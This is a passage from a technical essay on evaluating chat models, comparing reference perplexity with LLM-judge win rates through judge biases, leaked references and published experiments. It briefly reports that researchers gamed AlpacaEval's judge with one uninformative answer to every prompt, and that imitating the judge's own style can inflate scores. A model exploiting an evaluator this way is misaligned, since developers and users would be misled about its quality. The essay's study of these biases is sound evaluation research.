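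The score depends partly on the length of the reference answers. Short references give the key words more weight, but they also increase the penalty for an unexpected opening. Longer references reduce that penalty, but the score then depends mostly on how well the model predicts ordinary prose.

### Errors and leaked answers

Scoring by reference perplexity assumes the reference is correct. If a reference wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.02 at that point has a loss of 3.91 nats on the word, while one that gives it 0.90 has a loss of 0.11. A judge comparing the models' own answers could notice which one was right.

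Human-written references contain errors too, but errors in model-written ones are a particular problem because other models trained on the same model's answers may have learned them. Automatic checks miss some of these errors. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-4 often failed to correct the smaller models' wrong drafts. In the common-sense task, many of Mistral's answers passed a check of the final choice even though the reasoning was unsound. A model that predicted that reasoning would score better on reference perplexity.

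Leaked references distort the score in a different way. A model that has memorized a reference can give nearly every token in it a probability close to 1. If a model with a perplexity of 5.00 memorized 5% of the references perfectly, its geometric mean perplexity would fall to 4.61 without any improvement on the rest. This 8% drop is several times larger than the difference many comparisons are meant to detect.

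Leaks are a realistic concern for AlpacaEval because its prompts and stored answers are public. Lyu and colleagues cite evidence that LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, contains a significant share of AlpacaEval's data. A leaked prompt with someone else's answer may help a model write a better answer, which would affect its win rate. A leak distorts reference perplexity most directly when it includes the exact answer that the evaluator scores.

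Keeping the test set secret reduces the risk. Lyu and colleagues kept 4,258 prompts and human answers private and released a separate development set of 430. Models' win rates on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.98, so developers could still get useful feedback from the public set. They also chose a judge they could run themselves, because a hosted judge would have exposed the test data to its provider. An evaluator measuring reference perplexity needs to run the tested model themselves for the same reason, since that model receives every reference in full.

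An evaluator can look for leaks of public references by paraphrasing them and scoring both versions. A memorized answer should become much harder to predict when its wording changes. Answers a model hasn't memorized often do too, as the experiment with GPT-4's paraphrases showed, so a sign of a leak is a loss that rises far more than that of comparable models.

### Remedies and their limits

**Several references per prompt.** A second reference for the cast-iron pan might begin with "Wash", which would give model B credit for its usual opening. Ren and colleagues describe the underlying problem with a measure of how familiar a model is with an answer ŷ:

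F(ŷ) = Σ p(y | x) × s(y, ŷ), summed over all answers y

Here s measures how similar two answers are in meaning. If s is 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, F is the probability of the reference, so a model gets no credit for expressing the same meaning in other words. Adding references covers more wordings, but a long answer has too many acceptable versions to collect them all.

When a prompt has several reference answers, averaging their losses still estimates divergence from the writer's distribution, with less noise. Taking only the lowest loss penalizes a model less for having only one good style, but it no longer measures whether the model covers the writer's other answers.

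Collecting more answers from the same person won't remove that person's habits. Using several writers makes the score less dependent on any one of them, but the model with the best score is then a mixture of them all. Suppose half the answers come from a writer who always starts with "No" and half from one who always starts with "Wash". A model that gives each opening a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 nats on the first word. A model that gives one opening a probability of 0.98 and the other 0.02 has an average loss of 1.97, though users may see nothing wrong with its consistency.

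Averaging scores across the writers of the reference answers can hide such effects, so it helps to report a separate score for each writer. If one model has the lower perplexity with every writer, including writers unrelated to either model, its advantage is less likely to come from resembling a particular writer. If the ranking changes from writer to writer, the result depends on the choice of references.

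Rewriting all the references in a common style is cheaper than hiring more writers, but it can damage the content. In the 2024 experiments, Ren and colleagues had Mistral rewrite the human solutions in its own style. Only 73.7% of the GSM8K rewrites and 24% of the algebra rewrites passed an automatic check of the final answer.

**Scoring selected tokens.** Evaluators already mask the prompt, as the developers of Olmo 3 do, and they can mask parts of the answer too. Masking the first word of the cast-iron reference gives model B a perplexity of 1.20 and model A 1.35, which reverses the ranking. Masking works best for questions with a short factual answer. In a plan or a poem, it is much less clear which tokens contain the answer, and an evaluator who chooses them after seeing the scores can produce almost any ranking. The masked text also still affects the result, because the model uses it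 to predict the selected tokens and it may contain a clue.

**Subtracting a base model's log-likelihood.** Some references contain names or numbers that no model could predict. An evaluator can try to remove this difficulty by measuring how much fine-tuning improved the prediction:

gain = log p_tuned(y | x) − log p_base(y | x)

Zhang and colleagues describe a related measure from earlier work, "learnability", which compares a model's loss on each training example before and after training. Subtracting the base model's loss can also remove some of the boost to the score from an answer that leaked into the pretraining data, because the base model would predict that answer well too.

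Subtracting the base model's score can't change the ranking of two tuned models that share a base, because the same number comes off both. If their bases differ, the gain favours the model that started out worse. If fine-tuning lowers one model's perplexity from 8 to 5 and another's from 5 to 4, the first gains 0.47 nats per token and the second only 0.22, although the second predicts the references better. The gain is useful for studying what fine-tuning changed, but not for choosing the better finished model.

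**Showing an example of the style.** A model may predict the reference better once it has seen how the writer answers. Ren and colleagues use this idea in self-aligned perplexity, which they designed for choosing training data. The tested model first answers K prompts. To score a candidate answer to one prompt, they show the model its own answer to the next prompt as an example of style, with an instruction to follow it. The last prompt uses the answer to the first. If aᵢ is the model's own answer to prompt xᵢ, the score is

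self-aligned perplexity = (1/K) × Σ PPL(yᵢ | xᵢ, aᵢ₊₁), summed over the K prompts

The example comes from a different prompt so that the model can imitate its style but not copy the answer. Its effect on Mistral's perplexity was large on PIQA:

| Style of the example | Step-by-step answers | Direct answers | Redundant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 4.29 | 6.28 | 4.55 |
| Step-by-step | 3.82 | 4.05 | 3.92 |
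| Direct | 5.97 | 5.96 | 6.72 |
| Redundant | 4.03 | 4.25 | 4.03 |

With each example, answers in the same style as the example had the lowest perplexity, though in two cases the margin was less than 0.01. The examples also narrowed the gap between the styles with the highest and lowest perplexity, from 1.99 without an example to 0.24 with a step-by-step one.

As published, the method would make the bias worse for an evaluator ranking models, because it uses the tested model's own style and so raises the perplexity of references written in a different style. The evaluator would instead need to show every model the same example from the reference writer. That should reduce the penalty for an unfamiliar format, but the score would then partly measure how well a model copies an example. A user who asks about a cast-iron pan provides no such example, so the model that adapts best in the test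 may not answer best by default.

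## How the judge biases the win rate

A judge's verdict depends on how good the two answers are, but also on features that have little to do with quality, such as which answer comes first. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use a simple model of a biased verdict:

probability of preferring the tested model's answer = logistic(δ + b)

Here δ is the difference in quality between the two answers and b is the judge's bias towards the tested model's answer. A bias of 0.5 raises the tested model's probability of winning from 50% to 62% when the answers are equally good, but only from 95% to 97% when its answer is much better. Bias therefore distorts the win rate most when the answers are close in quality, and adding prompts doesn't average it out.

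### Length

Judges probably favour long answers because extra detail is easy to see and harder to check. The length-control regression removes much of this advantage, but it assumes that length has the same effect on all of a model's prompts. Human preferences vary more than that. Lyu and colleagues chose answers so that about half were longer than the opponent's and half were shorter, then tested how often two crude rules matched people's choices:

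| Kind of task | Always choose the shorter answer | Always choose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied passage | 65.6% | 28.3% |
| General questions | 61.6% | 33.3% |
| Brainstorming | 43.8% | 50.1% |
| Combining several documents | 42.8% | 54.8% |
| All eleven kinds of task | 53.2% | 43.1% |

People preferred short answers to factual questions and long ones when they wanted ideas or a synthesis, so a single correction for length will be too weak for some of these prompts and too strong for others. Overall, they preferred shorter answers, but in AlpacaEval's human data the longer answer usually won, so an evaluator can't assume that people like length for its own sake.

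Of the four judges that Lyu and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 70B had the smallest length bias. When its prompt included a human-written answer, the rates at which it chose longer and shorter answers differed by 1.4 percentage points, and they decided that no further correction was necessary. But a judge that chose longer and shorter answers equally often would still differ from the human annotators, who chose the shorter answer 10 percentage points more often than the longer one.

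### Position

The order in which a judge reads two answers affects the probability of each verdict. Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen-Plus and GLM-4-Plus judge AlpacaEval answers in both orders, and each model changed its verdict on more than 45% of the prompts.

Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders removes most of the bias. Suppose the tested model's answer is better by 0.5 in the formula above, and coming first is worth 1. The judge prefers it 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second. The average is 60%, close to the 62% that an unbiased judge would give. The small remaining error pulls the result towards 50%.

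If the judge gives only verdicts, evaluators usually count a pair as a tie when swapping the answers changes the verdict. How they treat ties can matter more than the bias. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its own answer over Llama 3.1 70B's in both orders on 51.8% of the prompts, and Llama's in both orders on 1.8%. Claude's win rate is 96.6% if ties are excluded and 75.0% if each tie counts as half a win. It was 88.0% when a panel of three other models judged the answers.

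### Style

Lyu and colleagues found that all four of their judges strongly preferred model-written answers to human-written ones. They suspect the judges favor the style of model prose and overlook other qualities, such as correctness. But people did not vote on those pairs, so some of the preference may be deserved.

*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) tests whether repetition affects a judge's verdicts, since some models fail to stop after their final answer and repeat themselves. Remeli and Hardt took 500 pairs of answers to reasoning problems and added three repeats of the question and answer to one answer in each pair. When both original answers were right or both were wrong, OpenAI's o3 chose answer A 65% of the time without the repeats, 29% with the repeats in A, and 81% with the repeats in B. When only one answer was right, the repeats made little difference.

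Presentation therefore matters most when correctness can't settle the comparison. This is common on AlpacaEval, where most prompts have many acceptable answers.

An evaluator can add other features of style to the length regression. Remeli and Hardt counted headings, bold phrases and lists as well as length. This works only for features that a program can count, which leaves out tone, confidence and flattery. Like length control, it can also remove credit that an answer deserves. Headings may help a reader find something in a long answer, but the regression removes credit for useful headings as well as decorative ones.

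### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. It's hard to measure because a strong model's answers may actually be better than the ones it's judging them against.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared the verdicts of eight models with human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference, 0.520, was the largest among the eight judges, and for three of the weaker models the difference was slightly negative. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the objects around the user. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

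The difference of 0.520 between the two agreement rates overstates the effect on the win rate. According to the published counts, people chose GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs, or 87.6%, and GPT-4 chose its own in 2,012, or 89.9%. Its self-preference added only about 2 percentage points to its win rate. The agreement rates differ so much partly because GPT-4 usually gave the better answer. Some of people's votes against it were probably mistakes or matters of taste, and a fair judge would have disagreed with those too.

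Chen and colleagues measure the effect on the win rate directly. They subtract the win rate that a panel of three strong models gives the judge's answers from the one the judge gives itself. These are results for 500 AlpacaEval prompts, with Llama 3.1 70B as the opponent:

| Judge | Its own win rate minus the panel's, in points |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.6 |
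| Qwen2.5 72B | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model | 4.8 |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | 0.6 |

The first result may have little to do with self-preference. A judge that chose at random would give its own answers a win rate of 50%, so if the panel gave them 5%, the difference would be 45 points. The larger judges differ from the panel by only a few points, some of which may be noise. The panel itself agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 prompts, and comparing a judge with the panel can't reveal a bias they share.

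Tasks that a program can check don't need a panel. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models judge answers against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was whether the code passed a particular test. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed code by the average rate at which it wrongly passed failed code from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

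GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failing code and 1.9% of other models', a ratio of 20. But GPT-5 was the best programmer in the group, so its mistakes were harder to spot. On tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed, GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to pass its own code as Claude's. Difficulty therefore explains much of the original ratio, but far from all of it.

Self-preference was weaker on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria. GPT-5 still gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100 after adjustment for its general strictness, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. The two Llama judges were harder on their own answers than on other models'. Pombal and colleagues also compared several ways of judging on IFEval. Self-preference was worst when the judge had to choose between two answers, as in AlpacaEval.

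The obvious correction is to replace the judge with an unrelated model from another company, since GPT-5 was also too lenient towards code from OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B. A panel of judges also helps. When five models from different companies voted on LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20 to 4.2. Some bias remained, partly because the panel's members tended to pass the same faulty code. More reasoning by the judge made no clear difference.

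Rewriting both answers in a common style also reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 do this for answers from the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1. The 8B model's bias towards its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and the 70B model's from 3.3 to 1.4. But with this method, the judge no longer evaluates the text that users would see.

In the standard version of AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Preview generates the baseline answers and also judges the comparisons. Self-preference therefore lowers the win rates of the tested models. If it lowers them all equally, their ranking stays the same. But it may lower the win rate less for a model that writes like GPT-4 Preview, which would give models trained on GPT-4 Preview's answers an advantage.

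### Do judges prefer predictable answers?

A judge isn't told which answer is its own, so something in the text must cause it to prefer that answer. Wataoka and colleagues propose that judges favour text they find predictable. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity under that model, so self-preference would be one result of this broader bias.

To test this, they computed the perplexity of both answers in each pair under the judge and grouped the pairs by the difference. They then compared how often the judge and people chose the first answer in each group. Most of the judges favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four of the six they tested this way did so more strongly than people. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models behaved similarly in a further test. At the same difference in perplexity, most judges chose their own answers about as often as another model's.

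If this explanation is right, a win rate partly measures the probability the judge assigns to the tested model's text, which makes it more like generative perplexity than reference perplexity. Suppose two equally good answers have perplexities of 3 and 4 under the judge. If b in the formula for a biased verdict equaled the difference in log-perplexity, ln(4/3), the judge would prefer the more predictable answer 57% of the time. A model whose answers were consistently more predictable under the judge would have this advantage on every prompt.

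Pombal and colleagues tested whether predictability explains all of self-preference. They sorted the answers by perplexity under each of nine open-weight judges and recalculated the ratio for the most predictable quarter:

| Benchmark | Self-preference ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |

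If judges responded only to perplexity, the ratios should be close to 1. The ratio is clearly higher for LiveCodeBench, slightly higher for HealthBench, and no higher for IFEval. The comparison is imperfect because the quarter of answers it uses covers a wide range of perplexities, and a judge's own answers may still be the most predictable within that quarter. The other three quarters contain too few of the judges' own answers to be informative.

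Judges may favor their own answers partly because they recognize them. When Pombal and colleagues asked the judges whether they had written each answer, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.88 for answers they recognized as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. A judge could recognize its own habits without preferring all predictable text.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of language bias, also suggests that perplexity has a limited role. Model judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, one in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer, despite instructions to ignore the language.

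They then checked whether perplexity explained the choices of one judge, M-Prometheus-14B. To limit the effect of phrasing, they had GPT-4.1 fit each option into the judge's usual wording and measured perplexity only on the words that contained the answer. The judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. Language explained some further variation, especially for less common languages such as Yoruba. Errors in the rewritten answers may have weakened the correlation.

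Not all of that 9% to 16% is bias, because a judge that can identify the right answer will usually assign it lower perplexity and will also be correct to prefer it. Remeli and Hardt's experiment is evidence against a bias toward predictable answers, since o3 marked answers down for repetition even though repetition lowers perplexity.

A win rate is therefore partly a likelihood score under the judge, but probably only to a small extent. The size of this component is unknown for AlpacaEval's judge, because Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4. The component could still decide a close comparison, or make win rate and perplexity agree for the wrong reason. If GPT-4 Preview both judges the answers and writes the references for perplexity, a model can improve both scores by imitating GPT-4 Preview. Taking the references from a different writer avoids this.

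### Good rankings from biased judges

Despite these biases, good judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. In Lyu and colleagues' data, Llama 3.1 70B matched the most common human choice 66.2% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single annotator. But over a whole test, one judge is less reliable than a group of annotators, because it may make the same kind of mistake on hundreds of prompts, while different annotators' mistakes partly cancel out.

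Such mistakes don't necessarily change a ranking. If every model writes equally long answers, for instance, length bias gives none of them an advantage. Remeli and Hardt tested how much judges' biases affect rankings on five benchmarks with known answers. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions, had between 10 and 27 models write answers, and asked a judge which of two answers was more likely to be correct. The judge did not see the right answer. They then converted the verdicts into a strength score for each model and compared the resulting ranking with the models' accuracy.

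With the small model gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the Spearman correlation was above 0.9 on four of the five benchmarks, and only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. Correcting for style and self-preference improved the rankings only slightly. The accuracy of the rankings is surprising because in about 58% of comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong. Even those comparisons helped rank the models, partly because the judge penalized repetition and models that repeated themselves also tended to be less accurate.

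The fifth benchmark, SimpleQA, consists of difficult factual questions, and gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of them. As a judge, it put 20% of model pairs in the wrong order when it compared answers pairwise, and 38% when it marked each answer as correct or incorrect.

This is the best evidence that biased judges can still rank models well, but it applies only to questions with a right answer. Requests for a poem or a weekend plan have no accuracy ranking to recover. Remeli and Hardt also left out models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, so the study gives little evidence about the small differences that developers often want to detect. It also didn't include models designed to exploit the judge, although researchers have achieved high win rates on AlpacaEval by giving the same uninformative answer to every prompt.

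### Giving the judge a reference answer

An evaluator can combine the two approaches by showing the judge a reference answer. The tested model still writes its own answer, so it doesn't have to predict the reference word for word. If the reference answer to the cast-iron pan question is "No, wash it by hand", a judge can accept an answer that opens with "Wash it by hand" and adds a reason.

Lyu and colleagues built HREF around this idea. An answer from Llama 3.1 405B serves as the opponent, and Llama 3.1 70B is the main judge. They tested whether a human-written answer in the judge's prompt brought its choices closer to those of annotators, who had not seen that answer:

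| Kind of task | Agreement without the human answer | Agreement with the human answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied passage | 64.8% | 73.0% |
| Reasoning over numerical data | 66.8% | 73.8% |
| Writing new text | 64.1% | 70.3% |
| Brainstorming | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| Checking facts | 69.0% | 64.0% |
| All eleven kinds of task | 66.2% | 67.9% |

The reference helped the judge most where it could settle a question of fact, although it also helped on tasks that asked for new text and made the judge worse on fact-checking. In brainstorming, a reference with one person's ideas may have distracted the judge from other good ones. The judge's ability also matters, since the smallest Llama judge agreed with people less often when it had the reference.

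HREF therefore uses different methods for different tasks. The judge sees the human answer for seven of them, but not for brainstorming and summaries. For general questions and fact-checking, a program chooses whichever answer is more similar to the human one. This combination agreed with people 69.4% of the time, though the real figure is probably a little lower because Lyu and colleagues chose the methods on the same data. Choosing the model with the lower perplexity on the human answer agreed with people 50.3% of the time. On single prompts, at least, the human answer was much more useful for informing a judge than for measuring perplexity.

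References matter most when the judge can't answer the question correctly itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with worked answers, and added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six models. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts when picking the correct answer from a pair, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

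| Reference in the judge's prompt | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Krumdick and colleagues found that GPT-4o was a poor judge of answers to questions it couldn't answer itself, and a worse one when given its own wrong answers as references. With an expert's answer as the reference, it judged these questions almost as well as the ones it could answer. A small judge, Qwen2.5 7B, could do better with expert references than GPT-4o did without them.

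With a kappa of 0.30, GPT-4o's verdict on any single question is weak evidence, but many such verdicts can produce a good ranking if the mistakes don't favour particular models. This may be why Remeli and Hardt's judge ranked models fairly well on questions it couldn't answer.

A bad reference can be worse than none. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the average kappa across five judges, each grading one answer at a time, was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Bad references also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 references for the 40 added questions, which came from an established benchmark, and found that 15 were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

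Judges don't always follow the reference answer. Some correctly accepted an answer when the reference was wrong, but more often they made a reasoning error and accepted answers that contradicted the reference.

A model can write the references if people check them. The average kappa was 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that experts had verified, compared with 0.69 with human-written references. Checking answers is usually cheaper than writing them, but the judge's self-preference may increase if it wrote the references.

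## Experiments on whether the two scores agree

In the example with three possible answers, tuning a model towards the judge's favourite could at first improve both scores, then worsen the perplexity while the win rate kept rising. Several experiments have found something similar in real models. None is an exact test, because nobody seems to have published a comparison of AlpacaEval win rates with perplexity on AlpacaEval's stored answers, although anyone could make one for open-weight models. The experiments instead compare a model's loss on held-out text with another measure of how good its answers are. They are more informative when the text closely resembles reference answers and the other measure closely resembles a win rate.

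### Training past the lowest loss

A developer who fine-tunes a model usually sets aside some example answers and tracks the model's loss on them. This validation loss falls, then rises as the model starts to memorise its training examples. The textbook rule is to stop training when the loss is lowest. Since the loss is the logarithm of perplexity, this selects the version with the lowest perplexity on the reference answers.

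*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the lowest validation loss didn't identify the best version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Validation loss got worse after one pass through the demonstrations, but further passes raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. OpenAI trained for 16 passes and used the reward model to choose the final version. The paper mentions the finding only briefly, so it's hard to tell how large either effect was.

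In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe a similar case in more detail. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B for 15 passes over 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers. They measured perplexity on 2,000 held-out examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of the model's own answers from 1 to 6. Perplexity and grades both rose during training, so the model got worse at predicting the held-out answers while its own answers improved. Models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters showed similar trends, as did models trained on other mixtures of data.

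Zhou and colleagues chose the final version by checking answers to 50 prompts by hand instead of relying on perplexity, and they settled on versions between the fifth and tenth pass. Crowd-workers rated the result as equal to or better than GPT-4 in 43% of comparisons and OpenAI's DaVinci003 in 65%. A model can therefore be good well after its perplexity has started to rise. But these comparisons don't include the version with the lowest perplexity, so they don't show how much the extra training helped.

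This experiment also used different prompts for the two scores. Perplexity was measured on Stack Exchange data, while ChatGPT graded answers to prompts that the researchers had mostly written themselves. Stack Exchange supplied 400 of the 1,000 training examples but only about 31% of the answer text, and more than half of that text came from the how-to site wikiHow. The model may have become worse at predicting Stack Exchange partly because it was learning to write like wikiHow.

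Another weakness is that ChatGPT was instructed to give the top grade only to answers with headings, bullet points or numbered lists, so some of the rise in grades may reflect better formatting rather than better advice.

### Likelihood during preference tuning

Shi, Land and colleagues came closer to comparing the two scores in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They tuned two chat models from Cohere, the 7-billion and 35-billion-parameter versions of Command R, with DPO and two related methods, using six settings for each. Their main public dataset was UltraFeedback, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one for each prompt. They trained on 62,600 of these pairs and kept 647 for validation.

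During training, they measured the average log-likelihood per token of the preferred answers in the validation set. This is the logarithm of reference perplexity with its sign reversed. They also had the models answer 433 other prompts, including coding tasks, reasoning problems and questions about a supplied text. A reward model scored each answer and a competitor's answer to the same prompt, and the difference between the two scores gave a win probability:

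win probability = logistic(score of the tested model's answer − score of the competitor's answer)

The win probability was often highest at middling likelihoods, whereas it would have risen steadily with likelihood if the two measures agreed. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the competitor, fitting a quadratic curve instead of a straight line reduced the typical error by 24% for the smaller model and 26% for the larger one. A quadratic curve can never fit worse than a line on the same data, but these reductions are large, equivalent to cutting the unexplained variance by 43% and 45%. The results were similar with four other competitors, including GPT-4o. However, many of the data points are successive versions from the same training run, so they are less independent than a plot might suggest.

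Shi and colleagues found that the likelihood of the preferred answers fell during DPO training. The model's own answers were better when this fall was small and worse when it was large. Reference perplexity would correctly rank an overtrained version below a good one, but it could rank a barely tuned version above both.

They suggest that the early improvement came from greater variety. With DPO, the ten most likely next tokens at first became more equal in probability. Later this trend reversed, often around when the win probability peaked. By then, the model was probably giving the words of the preferred answers too little probability and favouring less suitable words. With one of the other methods, the ten most likely tokens together lost probability to the rest of the vocabulary, and the answers became more random. These patterns were observed during training, so they don't prove that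 variety caused the improvement.

### Comparing finished models

Developers often need to compare models trained in different ways, which have less in common than versions from a single training run. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models from scratch, each with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters. They varied the amount of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and used mathematics problems for the last two stages. The finished models' validation perplexity was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy on six benchmarks, which covered mathematics, code, logic, tables and common sense.

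A reward model did much better than perplexity. For variants of a single 1-billion-parameter base model, its average score for a variant's solutions correlated with accuracy at about 0.62 to 0.84 on most of the benchmarks, though it did poorly on the common-sense one. Correlations tend to be weak when the models are all about equally good, but that can't fully explain why perplexity failed, because the reward model could distinguish between similar variants. However, the reward model had the advantage of size, with 8 billion parameters, and may have encoded knowledge that the smaller models lacked.

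Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, looked at perplexity before fine-tuning. They made 50 variants of a model with 1 billion parameters by continuing its pretraining with different objectives and mixtures of text. After fine-tuning all of them on the same tasks, they took each of the 1,225 possible pairs and checked whether the variant with the better score beforehand had turned out better:

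| Score before fine-tuning | Common-sense reasoning | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions answered from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33.2% | 38.0% | 35.4% |
| Perplexity when filling gaps in a text | 70.3% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| Accuracy on document questions after five examples | 69.6% | 76.6% | 70.4% |

Ordinary perplexity did worse than guessing, which would be right half the time. Picking the variant with the higher perplexity would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

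Differences in training objective probably explain much of this. Some variants were trained to predict the next token, and others to fill in short gaps. A model that practises filling gaps spends less time on next-token prediction, so its ordinary perplexity is worse, but it may still learn more that is useful after fine-tuning. Perplexity partly measures how closely the test resembles the training. Even a classifier that combined five scores was right only 73% to 75% of the time.

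*"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares perplexity and a judge's scores for the same fine-tuned models. The researchers sorted instruction data by several measures of quality, then trained separate models on the low, middle and high groups. For Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned on the Natural Instructions dataset, validation perplexity usually separated the groups clearly, with confidence intervals too narrow to see on the graph, while the judge's scores for the groups overlapped heavily.

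The two scores agreed on the clearest case. On that dataset, the group with high response ratios had distinctly lower perplexity than the other two groups, and its judge scores also tended to be high. The other results are harder to interpret. Perplexity may have picked up real differences in quality that were too small for the judge to detect so early in training, or differences in style that don't matter to users. A narrow confidence interval can't settle this, because a score can be precise without measuring quality.

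### Overconfidence

Qi and colleagues attribute perplexity's failure to miscalibration, which means that a model's probabilities don't match how often it is right. Suppose a model makes ten choices between two tokens, before and after some further training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices | 8, each with a probability of 0.6 | 9, each with a probability of 0.99 |
| Wrong choices | 2, with 0.4 on the right token | 1, with 0.001 on the right token |
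| Accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Average loss in nats | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| Perplexity | 1.81 | 2.01 |

After training, the model makes half as many mistakes, but its perplexity is worse. Its one remaining mistake accounts for about 99% of the total loss.

*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) found a related effect in ordinary language models. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions kept improving even when they had trained for so long that their validation loss was rising. A model gets such a question right if it gives the right option a lower loss than the others, however high that loss is. For example, if the loss on the right option rises from 2.0 to 2.3 while the loss on a wrong one rises from 2.2 to 3.0, the model predicts both worse but separates them better. In the experiments, the gap between right and wrong options kept widening as the validation loss rose. The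 models' performance at writing code also usually held up for some time after the validation loss had started to rise.

Fine-tuning can easily make a model overconfident. Once a model predicts most of the training tokens correctly, it can keep lowering its training loss by giving them higher probability, and it will often give equally high probability to wrong predictions on new answers. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect because it rewards the model for producing a good answer, not for keeping other good answers probable.

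Qi and colleagues saw signs of this when they varied the number of passes of reinforcement learning and sampled 16 solutions to each problem. Beyond four passes, the models found a correct solution to fewer problems, but the proportion of correct solutions on those problems kept rising. Someone who takes one answer per problem may well prefer the later versions because they are more reliable on the problems they can solve. Their perplexity could still be worse if the reference solution takes an approach they have almost stopped using.

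### Rescaling the temperature

If overconfidence is the only problem, an evaluator can fix it by changing the temperature before computing the perplexity. At temperature T, a token with an original probability of p gets a new probability of

p^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. Neither changes which token is the most probable. With the best temperature for each version of the model in the example, the losses become:

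| | Best temperature | Loss at a temperature of 1 | Loss at the best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.29 | 0.592 | 0.500 |
| After further training | 2.71 | 0.700 | 0.414 |

After rescaling, the later version has the lower loss as well as the higher accuracy. Rescaling lowers its probability for each right choice from 0.99 to about 0.85, which increases the loss a little, but raises the right token's probability in its one mistake from 0.001 to 0.07, which reduces the loss far more.

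Qi and colleagues could have tested their explanation by rescaling each model's probabilities in this way. If the rescaled perplexities correlated clearly with accuracy, overconfidence would explain much of the original failure. If the correlation stayed near zero, the cause might be something else, such as a difference in style, or a single temperature might be too crude, since a model can be overconfident about facts but well calibrated about punctuation.

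Rescaling can't restore agreement when a model's answers are better than the writer's. Take the earlier example in which a writer gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the judge prefers A. Treat each answer as a single token:

| Model | Win rate | Perplexity | Perplexity at the best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the writer | 50% | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Nearly always gives A | 74% | 10.1 | 2.83 |
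| Nearly always gives D, which the writer never gives | 98% | 100 | Just above 4 |

Almost all of the penalty disappears for the model that nearly always gives A, but it still can't beat the model that matches the writer, which has the lowest possible expected loss. The third model gets its best perplexity when the temperature is so high that it gives the four answers almost equal probability. Even then, its perplexity is the worst of the three, although its win rate is the highest.

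The rescaled perplexity also measures a different system from the one users see, unless the chatbot samples at the same temperature. It is therefore more useful for explaining why the two scores disagree than for replacing either.

### Possible objections

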